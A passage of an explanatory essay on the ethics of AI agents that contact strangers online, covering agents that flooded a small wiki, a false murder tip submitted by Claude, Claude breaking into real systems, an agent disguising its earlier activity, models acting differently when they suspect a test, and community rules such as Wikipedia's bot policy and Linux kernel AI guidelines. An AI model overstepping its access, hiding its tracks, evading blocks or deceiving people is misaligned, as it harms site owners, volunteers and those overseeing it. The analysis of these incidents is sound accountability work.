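After the report was published, volunteers searched elsewhere for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September outside researchers had traced the agents to more than 20 other sites, including university link shorteners and a directory of software packages. Reuters, which reviewed the findings of six researchers and groups, said the behaviour was not hacking and was in some ways "closer to spam".

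Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. A teacher could undo those edits in a few minutes. It was more troubling that agents fetched public crime statistics using access keys other people had left exposed, and that one user's key ended up in a log anyone could read.

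It is also less certain who ran these agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that much of the activity lacked independent confirmation and that nobody had linked most of the newly found sites to a company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The owner of a small site can therefore see that an agent has visited without knowing whom to complain to.

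On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool that it hosts and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that this was not a successful hack, but also that the foundation discovered the activity itself rather than hearing of it from OpenAI. WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) likewise describes the foundation finding signs of OpenAI's agents in its own systems. The foundation evidently has people who can investigate strange traffic, while Leitner's moderator could only delete pages.

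### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police ask the public for help. Claude filled in a form there and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder listed on the site. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

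The false tip probably took up no detective's time. A more convincing one might have, and could also have given a family false hope. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," the department said in a statement. It called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

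The agent's task made contact with strangers likely, even though it wasn't hard and nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Many web pages have forms, and someone reads the submissions to most of those forms. A person choosing the pages would surely have left out a murder tip line, or at least told the agent to stop before pressing "submit".

Anthropic described the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions Claude had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case, Claude submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic called most of the cases "persistence", meaning that Claude had worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. It judged the impact minimal. It notified each government agency involved,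 briefed the White House and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects strangers more reliably than better training, because an agent without internet access can't send a false tip to a website. The UK institute wants its tests to remain realistic, so it still allows internet access when staff justify it, and it has begun adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Anthropic's suspension covers evaluations, but its report also discussed actions during the company's ordinary internal use, where agents may still need the web.

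### How long people waited

The delays below run from an agent's first known action against the people concerned.

| Case | Days until discovery | Who discovered it | Days until those affected learned |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| UK institute, from 25 July | 3 | The institute's security team | 10 at most |
| DseWiki, from 24 May | 9 as spam, about 90 to 100 as the work of AI agents | The moderator, then outside researchers | 103 at most |
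| Philadelphia police, 18 July | 81 at most | Anthropic | 81 |

Two of these figures are upper limits because the operators haven't given exact dates. The institute told GitHub and its users some time before publishing on 4 August. For DseWiki, the limit is 4 September, when Leitner posted a notice that mentions AI agents. He posted it in the morning, so he had probably heard from the researchers or a reporter shortly before. Anthropic has reported when it told the police, but apparently not when it found the tip, so it is unclear whether finding the tip or deciding to report it took up most of the 81 days.

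In all three cases, the people affected seem to have learned the truth only when publication was near. This did little damage in the institute's case, because it published within a week of discovery. The police heard from Anthropic two days before everyone else. If OpenAI staff did find the wiki on 21 June, 75 days passed before the story came out, and the moderator was still deleting pages by hand for the first five weeks. OpenAI could have told the moderator in June who was responsible and that the flood was over, and could have offered to delete the pages itself.

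## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

When Wu and Lu sent flawed patches to kernel maintainers, they had a hypothesis, a list of bugs and a procedure for withdrawing each patch, and they later put their names on a paper. The agent that thanked Rob Pike had a five-word goal. By Willison's timeline, it logged Pike's address at 18:37 on Christmas Day and had sent the email by 18:43. During those six minutes, nobody at Sage needed to choose Pike, read the email or know about it.

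An ethics board that assesses a protocol can't assess recipients who haven't been chosen yet. Labour also used to limit how many strangers a researcher could bother. Someone on the Zurich team had to read every comment, and the team posted fewer than 1,800 in about four months. An operator can let an agent contact more strangers without spending any more time. But most operators want to know what the agent can do, not how strangers react to it, so they seldom have a reason to withhold information from anyone.

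### Asking whoever runs the place

An operator may not know whom an agent will write to, but usually knows where it will write. MJ Rathbun's operator knew the agent would send code to open-source projects, and Bryan Jacobs knew his agent would edit Wikipedia. One answer from a maintainer or moderator would have covered everything the agent did there. In both cases the answer was already posted, so the operator only needed to read a page.

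Asking for permission also takes up maintainers' time, and if a thousand operators each write to the same maintainer, the requests themselves become a nuisance. Operators should therefore have the agent read the posted rules, write to the maintainer personally only where the rules don't cover the case, and treat an unanswered question as a no. Email has no moderator who could agree on everyone's behalf, so the operator has to approve each email the agent sends to a stranger.

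Some communities have begun to write rules for bots. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders who claimed to be AI agents (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). One sender had surveyed the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. Of the 477 servers that responded, 257 required newcomers to apply, and eight of those included an instruction for bots in the form, such as a request to answer with the sum of 24 and 24. The sender claimed not to have applied to any of them. Instructions like these catch careless agents, but it would be more useful to an honest operator if the form said plainly whether agents may join.

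### Counting volunteers' time

A person may spend twenty minutes writing a careful letter that takes up two minutes of a stranger's time. When an agent writes the letter, those two minutes may be the only human time spent. Ethics boards were already wrong to leave volunteers' hours out of their assessments, and the omission matters more when the sender's effort no longer limits how many messages are sent.

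A good contribution can be worth the time it takes to review. Developers who reviewed Repairnator's patches got working fixes, and people don't consider it scandalous when job applicants and salespeople take up strangers' time. But an operator rarely knows beforehand whether an agent's work will be good, so a rough estimate of the reviewing time would still help. Fifty pull requests at 20 minutes each would take almost 17 hours of other people's time. An operator who had worked this out might send five first and see how many the developers merge.

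An estimate would not have protected DseWiki, because OpenAI had not planned for its agents to post anything. An operator needs a limit built into the system to guard against such surprises, for example one that halts an agent after ten posts until a person has looked at them.

### Saying that you are an AI, and who answers for you

Researchers proposed identifiers for agents before the incidents of 2025 and 2026. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that would link an agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues thought identifiers were most warranted where an AI makes financial transactions or contacts real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that people could use an ID to act against the specific agent causing harm, much as an operating system can restrict one process without stopping the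 others. With such IDs, DseWiki's owner might have blocked one company's agents instead of putting a password on the whole wiki.

Few products worked this way at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with their developers:

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---:|
| No documented default of disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
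| Published names and network addresses that a website can check | 7 |
| Explicitly use the same kind of identification as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

ChatGPT Agent was the one that signed its requests. The index is based on what companies document, not on tests of the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their makers have written down. Signing is also voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on recognising browsing agents, points out that voluntary schemes are no use against agents that don't identify themselves.

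An agent that openly identifies itself may even be worse off than one that hides. Schneier's other correspondent, which signed itself Tenner, claimed to be a Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and a rule against claiming to be human if anyone sincerely asked. It complained that websites' defences had treated it like a scraper that hides: "Declared and undeclared draw the same 403," the code for a refused request. It argued that every incentive favoured concealment. A reader suspected that a person was posing as the agent, and Schneier replied, "Possibly," but the complaint deserves an answer either way.

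Some evidence suggests that sites turn declared agents away. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited merchants' websites with automated clients that named themselves and their operator. Three of four large merchants blocked these clients from the pages showing actual offers. In a census of 555 sites, neither of the two clients used could read the home page at 105 (19%). The share ranged from 8% of sports and venue sites to 43% of the 35 travel sites. The census included no disguised client, so it can't show how many of the 105 sites would have admitted one.

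Web browsers have faced the same incentive. According to Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Chrome's identifying text also includes the names of Mozilla and Safari, because many sites switch features off for browsers they don't recognise. The AI company Perplexity went further and gave its browser, Comet, the same text as Chrome. Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification.

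All this is a good reason for sites to treat declared agents better, but it doesn't entitle an agent to hide. If a site's owner refuses an agent that has declared itself, the agent overrides that decision by coming back in disguise. Owners who want agents to declare themselves could reward those that do, perhaps with a section for labelled posts or slower but reliable access. Signed requests make this easier, because an impostor can't simply copy the name of a well-behaved agent.

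Volunteers also need to know who can stop the agent, which a label alone doesn't tell them. But naming the operator carries risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target an agent's users or could steal the IDs, and Jacobs had reason to resent editors' interest in his LinkedIn account. Instead of a legal name, an operator could publish an address where someone reads complaints and can switch the agent off, which is what Scott Shambaugh most needed on the first day.

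### Stopping at the first refusal

Most people give up when a stranger tells them no, partly because trying again takes effort and is embarrassing. Effort and embarrassment don't hold an agent back, as Shambaugh and Wikipedia's editors found.

AI agents can be built to stop when refused, at least by a website. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes a test in which ChatGPT read a site's instructions to automated visitors, found that they excluded it and stopped. When Cloudflare replaced the instructions with a block page, ChatGPT stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under other names.

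A person's refusal can be ambiguous. A maintainer who closes a pull request may never want to see the agent again, or may want the same change with a test added. There may also be good grounds to appeal, and an agent that gave up at every error message would be useless. The best rule is probably for the agent to stop contacting the person or community that refused and report to its operator, who then decides whether to write personally.

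An instruction to stop may not be enough either. After its own incident, UK AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. Operators therefore need to be able to cut off an agent's accounts and network access. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index, but these controls are for the user and do little for a stranger who can't reach that user.

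### Telling people quickly and cleaning up

The operator usually has the only full record of what an agent did. While DseWiki's moderator was guessing at the source of thousands of pages, OpenAI had the answer in its logs. Operators therefore have at least as strong a duty to tell people what their agents did as Wu and Lu had to tell people about their patches.

Reporting incidents quickly does lead to mistakes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and on 30 July 2026 described three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August it found that the search had missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident. Anthropic also revised its first explanation, which was that Claude had apparently mistaken its targets for part of a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that view despite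 considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

A company whose system an agent has entered needs to know what the agent did, when, and how to undo it. It can change its passwords without knowing why the agent acted as it did, so the operator can send those facts within days and publish the explanation when it is ready. Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access* reports that Washington State's attorney general has recommended requiring organisations that use AI to inform residents if an agent accesses their personal information without authorisation. Such a law would not have helped DseWiki, whose problem was junk rather than stolen data.

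An operator needs the host's agreement before cleaning up after an agent. The agent in the UK institute's test edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and a well-meaning operator who quietly deletes everything could likewise destroy what a moderator needs to see. It is better to send the host a list of the agent's activity and offer to remove anything the host doesn't want kept.

### Trying it on a replica first

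An operator can test an agent on a copy of a forum, or with a mailbox that stores outgoing messages without delivering them. With such a mailbox, Sage would have seen in November 2025 that its agents were inventing facts and addresses, before any charity received a message.

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic simulated the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulations. Two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from this result about how they would behave in the real world.

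The uncertainty affects good results as well as bad ones. If an agent behaves badly in a replica, its operator has a reason to keep it there, even if it might have behaved better outside. Good behaviour in a replica justifies a small live trial, with few contacts and someone monitoring the agent. Replicas need monitoring too. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Ciaran Martin, who criticised the UK institute for testing without monitoring, told Scientific American that Anthropic's tests had the same failing.

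### Consent, debriefing and secrecy

Individual consent is hard to apply to AI agents that choose whom to contact, because operators can't ask people the agent hasn't picked yet. The agent could ask each person once it finds them, but that request would itself be unsolicited contact. Pike would probably have been just as unhappy with an email asking permission to thank him. Operators can still get consent when they recruit people in advance, and researchers still need it when they use agents to study people.

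Debriefing doesn't make up for much either. It is meant to correct a false belief, and Pike had none, since he knew from the email that an AI had written it. Shambaugh needed the agent to stop much more than he needed an explanation of the experiment. Debriefing people who never noticed an agent's message would mean sending them another email from the same project.

The Minnesota and Zurich researchers argued in their defense that people who knew about their experiments would have behaved differently. Operators can seldom make this argument when they are studying their agents' behavior. Sage could have invited programmers to sign up for emails from AI agents and still learned how the agents chose whom to email and what they wrote. Only the model might need to be unaware of the test for it to be realistic.

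Secrecy is sometimes justified. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others, defends covert tests for discrimination. It cites a study in which researchers used automated browsers to send inquiries to Airbnb hosts. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. Hosts who knew about the test would presumably have been more careful, and the public has a strong interest in knowing whether they discriminate. Someone could use an AI agent for a similar study today, but it would be a field experiment with a hypothesis and a named investigator, and an ethics board could review it as one.

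### The kindness emails before an ethics board

Sage probably had no duty to consult a board, and a board might have found no human subjects in a project that studies AI models. Suppose the board had treated the recipients as subjects anyway and considered waiving their consent:

| Condition for a waiver | The kindness emails | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | An unwanted thank-you note is an ordinary annoyance | Probably |
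| Impracticable without a waiver | Sage could have kept the emails as drafts or sent them to volunteers | No |
| Identifiable private information needed in that form | The address was in public code records, and email needs an address | Yes, if it applies at all |
| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Each email took about a minute, though it made some people angry | Probably |
| Further information afterwards, where appropriate | The email named the project but not the goal behind it | Partly |

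The emails clearly fail the practicability test. Sage's other plans for its agents may justify giving them email accounts, but unsent drafts would have shown just as well whom an agent chose to email and what it wrote. Sage needed real people only for the replies, and volunteers could have written those.

The board would have reached the right answer for a rather narrow reason. If neither drafts nor volunteers had been practicable, it might well have approved the emails, whether there were three or three hundred, because the conditions don't cover how many people a study will bother. It would also have had to decide before Christmas, knowing only the goal "Do random acts of kindness". The members might have pictured agents donating to charity or answering questions on a forum. A board can approve a goal like that responsibly only by attaching limits, such as a maximum of ten recipients and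 a person's approval for each.

### Is an agent on an errand just a browser?

Most agents carry out tasks for a user, such as finding a hotel room, and are not experiments. Nobody needs a hotel's consent to open its website or write to its front desk, and requiring consent before every contact would forbid ordinary business. It is hard to see why this should change when software does these things for the guest. Educated Guesswork compares agents to the personal assistants that executives have always had and most people can't afford.

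This argument has done well in court. Perplexity told the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit that its shopping agent acts no differently from a person using a web browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). EFF argued that if websites could forbid tools under the federal anti-hacking law, they could also forbid password managers and screen readers, and large sellers could block price comparison. On 4 August 2026 the court lifted an order against Perplexity. It found that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

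The ruling is narrow. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, and noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms for users. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds that the court declined to decide cases where a developer has a different degree of control over its agent.

Amazon rejected the comparison with a browser. It instead likened Comet to a food-delivery app taking orders for restaurants, and complained that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to leave Amazon out (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). A restaurant that doesn't want to work with a delivery app can reasonably object if the app keeps sending orders. But Amazon's objection was also partly commercial, because it earns money from sponsored products that an agent can ignore.

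The errand argument seems right for reading web pages and buying through an automated checkout. A server responds, the shop wants customers, and no volunteer loses time. The argument is much weaker for a message that a person has to read and deal with. It also assumes that a user is directing the tool. A shopper who sends an agent to Amazon has chosen Amazon, but nobody at Sage had chosen to contact Rob Pike. And if an agent is only a tool, whoever runs it has in effect sent all of its messages, which makes it harder to excuse an operator who doesn't know who received them.

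### Where to draw the line

Neither the type of goal an agent has nor the number of people it contacts is enough on its own to decide whether it needs approval. Requiring approval only for open-ended goals would have covered the kindness emails and MJ Rathbun, but not the OpenAI agents that overran DseWiki while answering narrow research questions. Requiring it only for agents that contact many people could miss acts like MJ Rathbun's worst, which was aimed at one man, yet cover an agent that tells 500 customers when their parcels will arrive and bothers hardly anyone.

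A better rule is that if a person will have to deal with a message, an operator should approve it before the agent sends it, unless the user chose that recipient or the recipient invites messages of that kind.

| Case | Does a person have to deal with it? | Chosen or invited? | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from an online shop | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Thanking Rob Pike | Yes | No | Yes |
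| Sending code to matplotlib | Yes | Only with a human behind it who understands the change | Yes |
| Leaving notes for other agents on DseWiki | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sending a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police | Yes | No, the police want real tips | Yes |
| Answering a buyer about a used keyboard | Yes | Yes, the seller had advertised it | No |

*Muse Said He Was Home*, from Chatbots Behaving Badly, describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle messages about a keyboard he was selling. By Robb's account, Muse accepted a lower price without his approval, gave a buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, wrote "Yep I'm here!" even though Robb was out. Robb then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but it gave the address out again when he tested it with friends.

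The line allows Muse to answer the buyer. Its mistakes were making a deal and sharing an address without authority, and telling the buyer something false. Users therefore need to approve commitments and the sharing of private details separately, even on an errand where every contact is welcome. The buyer had no idea he was dealing with software, so telling him would have helped him too.

Errands that agents run for individual users also add up. If 200 people each have an agent send one question to the same maintainer, each person has chosen the recipient and made only one contact, but at two minutes a question the maintainer loses almost seven hours. Reading adds up too. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite network data in which crawling triggered by users' actions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Limits on individual operators can't prevent this. The maintainer needs to be able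 to post one refusal that covers all 200 agents, which will work only if the agents read it and don't return under another identity.

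## What communities and platforms can enforce

A community needs ways to keep out agents that ignore a posted refusal, or to undo what they have done. Wikipedia has one of the most developed systems for this because its editors dealt with automated accounts long before language models could write an article.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that edits without a person deciding on each change. In the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, approval works as follows:

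1. **Request.** The operator, who must be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work, publicly describes exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast. The request links to discussions showing that other editors want the task done.
2. **Trial.** A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes, while other editors comment.
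3. **Decision.** The group approves the task, declines it or extends the trial. An approved bot runs from its own account, with a name that shows it is automated.
4. **Operation.** The bot's user page names the operator's account. The operator answers complaints, repairs any damage and files a new request for each new kind of task.
5. **Revocation.** Any editor can ask for an approval to be re-examined, and the group can add conditions or withdraw it. An administrator can immediately block a bot that runs without approval or outside its terms.

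The responsible person doesn't have to give a legal name. Under the policy, operators should handle complaints on Wikipedia itself, partly because email can compromise anonymity. An operator with an established account has a history and reputation they would rather not lose, so editors can hold them accountable without knowing who they are. With this approach, Bryan Jacobs would not have faced questions about his LinkedIn account.

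Jacobs's agent, TomWikiAssist, would almost certainly have failed at the first step. "Work on articles you find interesting" is not a precise task, and the policy bars unsupervised bots from making changes that normally need human judgment, even spelling corrections. Operators also shouldn't use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot, so editors with questions would have been talking to Jacobs from the start.

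Approval can be slow. An April 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval* includes four requests from March to June 2023 that were still open, at least one because the operator had not yet responded. Someone who wants to try out an agent over a weekend will be tempted to skip approval, and can do so by registering an ordinary account. The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over operators, so the system depends on volunteers noticing the agent's edits.

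Some of the policy's limits also assume a large site with many people watching. A bot should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute. The agents that overran DseWiki made about 13,000 edits in a week, an average of only 1.3 a minute. Wikipedia's limit would hardly have slowed them, yet one moderator couldn't keep up.

### "Wikipedia is not a laboratory"

Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not also covers research. Anyone may analyse its articles and discussions, but the policy forbids research that disrupts the community or damages articles, even temporarily. Researchers who break this rule can lose their editing rights. Before starting a potentially controversial project, they should raise it at the Village Pump, a public discussion page. The policy also advises researchers to disclose their institution and intentions on their user pages.

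This is less strict than the Linux kernel's guidelines, which require each developer to agree before researchers study their behaviour. On Wikipedia, a public discussion can decide whether research goes ahead, even for people who never see the discussion. That seems sensible for a site with so many editors, and it also lets experienced volunteers point out problems that an ethics board would miss.

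The rule would clearly have covered someone who planted false facts to see how long they lasted. It fits an agent less well, because an operator like Jacobs can sincerely believe he is improving the encyclopedia, not doing research. The bot policy and the March 2026 guideline against using language models to generate or rewrite articles both cover him whatever his purpose. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, told Reporters' Lab that she liked the guideline because it was simple and clear. That also helps operators, who can read it in a minute and know that an article-writing agent is unwelcome.

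### Rules for AI-written code

Matplotlib requires each contribution to have a human behind it who can show that they understand the change. A maintainer can ask, for example, why the old code was slow or what the new code might break. Someone who submitted a model's output without reading it may be unable to answer, but they could also pass the question to the model. Current models explain code well, so a good written reply is weak evidence that the sender understands the change. The rule was easy to apply to MJ Rathbun because the account openly identified itself as an agent.

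Every Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies their right to submit the code. The kernel's documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding that line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who signs must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

Part of the document addresses the agents themselves. An assistant that looks for bugs must first read the kernel's contribution rules in full. If it finds a nontrivial bug, it must try to trigger it, write a fix and test the fix. It must also state what it could not build or test, because maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". Only a person may send the result, since "the assistant must never send anything itself".

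That last rule would have kept MJ Rathbun from sending any code to the kernel, however good it was. An agent can also follow the rule without working out whether a maintainer would welcome a particular patch. But the rule only restrains agents that read and obey it, and a documentation page is unlikely to have deterred the agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code in the UK institute's test.

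Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* lets maintainers treat an AI-written patch like any other, ask for extra testing, review it after human-written patches or reject it outright. Contributors shouldn't submit work they can't explain and defend, and maintainers may reject such work without a detailed review. If maintainers had to find the exact fault in every bad patch before refusing it, they would lose more time than the sender had spent.

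### How the kernel's AI label failed

The Linux kernel also tried labelling patches written with AI help. From Linux 7.0 onwards, these were supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The idea came out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus on AI. Levin promised a document but didn't commit to enforcing it.

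By July, several developers wanted to change the tag or drop it. On the kernel mailing list, Jeff Layton (2026) complained that not everyone used it, that it was free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that they should get people to follow the rule. He didn't care which model someone named and only wanted to know that they had used one. Vlastimil Babka thought enforcement was impossible, because a contributor who left out the tag could deny using AI.

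Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a compromise that shortened the tag to "LLM", for large language model. He also said at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them. The shorter tag was in the rules by September, but some AI use still went undisclosed. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the next version carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out deliberately.

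In October, Levin himself proposed removing the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed. By 5 November, the tag was gone from the kernel's page on AI assistants. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, according to LWN's account of the decision, which LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes. LWN suggests putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

LPAR, a personal blog, objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI wrote the code behind a serious defect. A record of where code came from was useful in the Minnesota affair, when developers could find the commits to recheck because they came from the university's email addresses. But an AI tag that many contributors leave out would be of little help in a similar emergency, because a search for it would mostly turn up the work of people who had been honest.

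Torvalds called it idiotic to tell people not to use AI for particular tasks. He compared this to forbidding compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, and argued that what matters is whether developers understand their work. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, thought the project needed clear expectations even if some people ignored them. Pinchart seems right. With a rule that maintainers can't verify, honest contributors still know what to do, and a maintainer has a reason to refuse the next patch from someone who has plainly lied.

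### Closing the door to pull requests

Most open-source projects accept code through a platform, and the platform decides what controls they have. In February 2026, GitHub, which hosts matplotlib, introduced settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has given access. Previously, maintainers could shut out new or unknown accounts only temporarily.

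These settings work whether or not an agent admits what it is, which is a major advantage over labels. But they also shut out every human newcomer, so a collaborators-only rule would have kept beginners out of matplotlib along with MJ Rathbun. A project can invite promising newcomers individually, but someone has to find them by other means.

An agent can also bypass a closed pull-request page by using other channels. The UK institute's agent sent messages and files directly to people, and MJ Rathbun did most of its damage on its own blog. Linux kernel maintainers can't use these settings for their main work, because contributors send patches by email.

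### Blocking and undoing

Wikis keep earlier versions of their pages, so an editor can usually undo a bad change in a few seconds. Deleting a whole article takes longer because it normally requires a discussion of about a week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes how Wikipedia's editors allowed an administrator to delete an AI-generated article quickly if it meets certain criteria. They were worried about people producing bogus articles faster than volunteers could remove them.

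Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, thinks an agent can disrupt Wikipedia on a much larger scale than a human editor can, even one who uses a language model. Quick deletion helps, but somebody still has to find each page and judge it.

Blocking an account stops an agent only if the operator can't or won't open another. TomWikiAssist stayed on its blocked account and argued, which made it easy to find. Reddit shadowbanned most of the Zurich team's original accounts within two weeks, but the experiment still ran for about four months. Opening accounts used to take some effort, but an agent with a browser and an email address can often open them itself, as the UK institute's agent did.

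Communities sometimes respond to an unconsented experiment by blocking the whole group the experimenters belong to. Linux kernel developers could do this to the University of Minnesota because its patches came from known email addresses. It is much harder to establish who an agent is affiliated with, and a ban on everything written with Claude would affect thousands of people who have no connection to the agent that caused it.

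### What Reddit changed after the Zurich study

Reddit can do things its moderators can't, such as compare the network addresses of accounts or demand proof that a user is human. It announced three relevant changes in the year after the affair:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Plans to use outside services to check that account holders are human, without Reddit learning their names |
| November 2025 | Developers and researchers must apply before using Reddit's programming interface, which lets software read and post |
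| March 2026 | Labels for automated accounts, and a human check for accounts that behave suspiciously |

The Zurich study was probably only one reason for Reddit's changes. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, also cited new legal requirements when he announced the first change. Some countries now require platforms to check users' ages. Reddit also sells access to its data, so it has a commercial interest in controlling who collects it.

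These measures probably would not have stopped the Zurich team. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, so that person could have passed any human check and then kept posting the model's text. Honest operators will label their bots, but the team was unlikely to, since it had already broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. The application process might have made it harder to collect posters' histories for the personalised comments, but anyone could still have read a profile in a browser and typed a reply.

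The changes are more useful against cheaper operations, in which one person runs hundreds of accounts and can't complete a check for each. Even if determined impostors get through, the changes also usefully give honest operators a standard way to identify an agent, which Reddit's moderators can then allow or ban.

Stricter checks would catch more of them but would reduce members' privacy. Tapping a fingerprint reader reveals little more than that somebody is holding a device, and an operator can tap it on behalf of an agent. Identity documents are much harder to fake in bulk, but checking them leaves some company with a record linking a person to an account, and that record may leak or a court may demand it. People who post about abuse, illness or their employer have good reason to avoid that. The Zurich accounts posed as a rape victim and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. If Reddit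 demanded documents to keep such impostors out, real survivors might be among the first to leave.

### Who does the enforcing

Nearly all of these tools depend on volunteers. Even the organisations behind Wikipedia leave its editors to set and enforce the rules. Wikimedia Australia told Information Age that it teaches new editors the site's editorial policies but does not develop or enforce them.

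In November 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes stepped down from reviewing patches to the Linux kernel's memory management code. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (2026) quotes his complaint that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Such patches made up about half of what he saw, if not more. The kernel already had detailed rules on AI, and its maintainers could reject patches without a full review. But a reviewer has to open a patch to find out that it deserves no review, and doing this for many bad patches can take a whole evening.

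AI-written patches are also helping the kernel a lot. In the same month, Tom's Hardware reported Torvalds's view of the latest version in *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs safely inside it, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. This doesn't contradict Stoakes, because someone has to review good fixes too, and that work could wear reviewers out even as the code gets better.

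Reviewers can use AI as well. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a budget for using Meta's models. The kernel developer Jakub Kicinski said in August that several leading models examine each patch, to filter out problems that one of them has made up. Automated review could save people from reading hopeless patches, but it evidently didn't save Stoakes enough time, and it depends on money that few volunteer projects have.

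Small sites have the fewest options. DseWiki had no approvals group or review bot, so Helmut Leitner put a password on it, which did little harm because the wiki was so quiet. A password would do much more harm to a small forum that gains a few new members each week. If a site has no active moderator, an agent may go unnoticed. Such sites probably attract agents looking for somewhere to leave notes, since nobody deletes the notes.

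### Should communities decide for themselves?

The best reason to let communities make the rules is that they want different things. Barkeep49, an influential Wikipedia editor, told Reporters' Lab that it matters to Wikipedians that humans write their content. Torvalds considers it absurd to care which tool a programmer used. Matplotlib's maintainers rejected a small improvement because they wanted a beginner to make it. Each position is reasonable for the people who hold it, and a single rule imposed from outside would be wrong for at least one of these communities. Posch notes that most open-source projects have banned or sharply restricted AI-written contributions, while the Linux kernel project is trying roughly the opposite.

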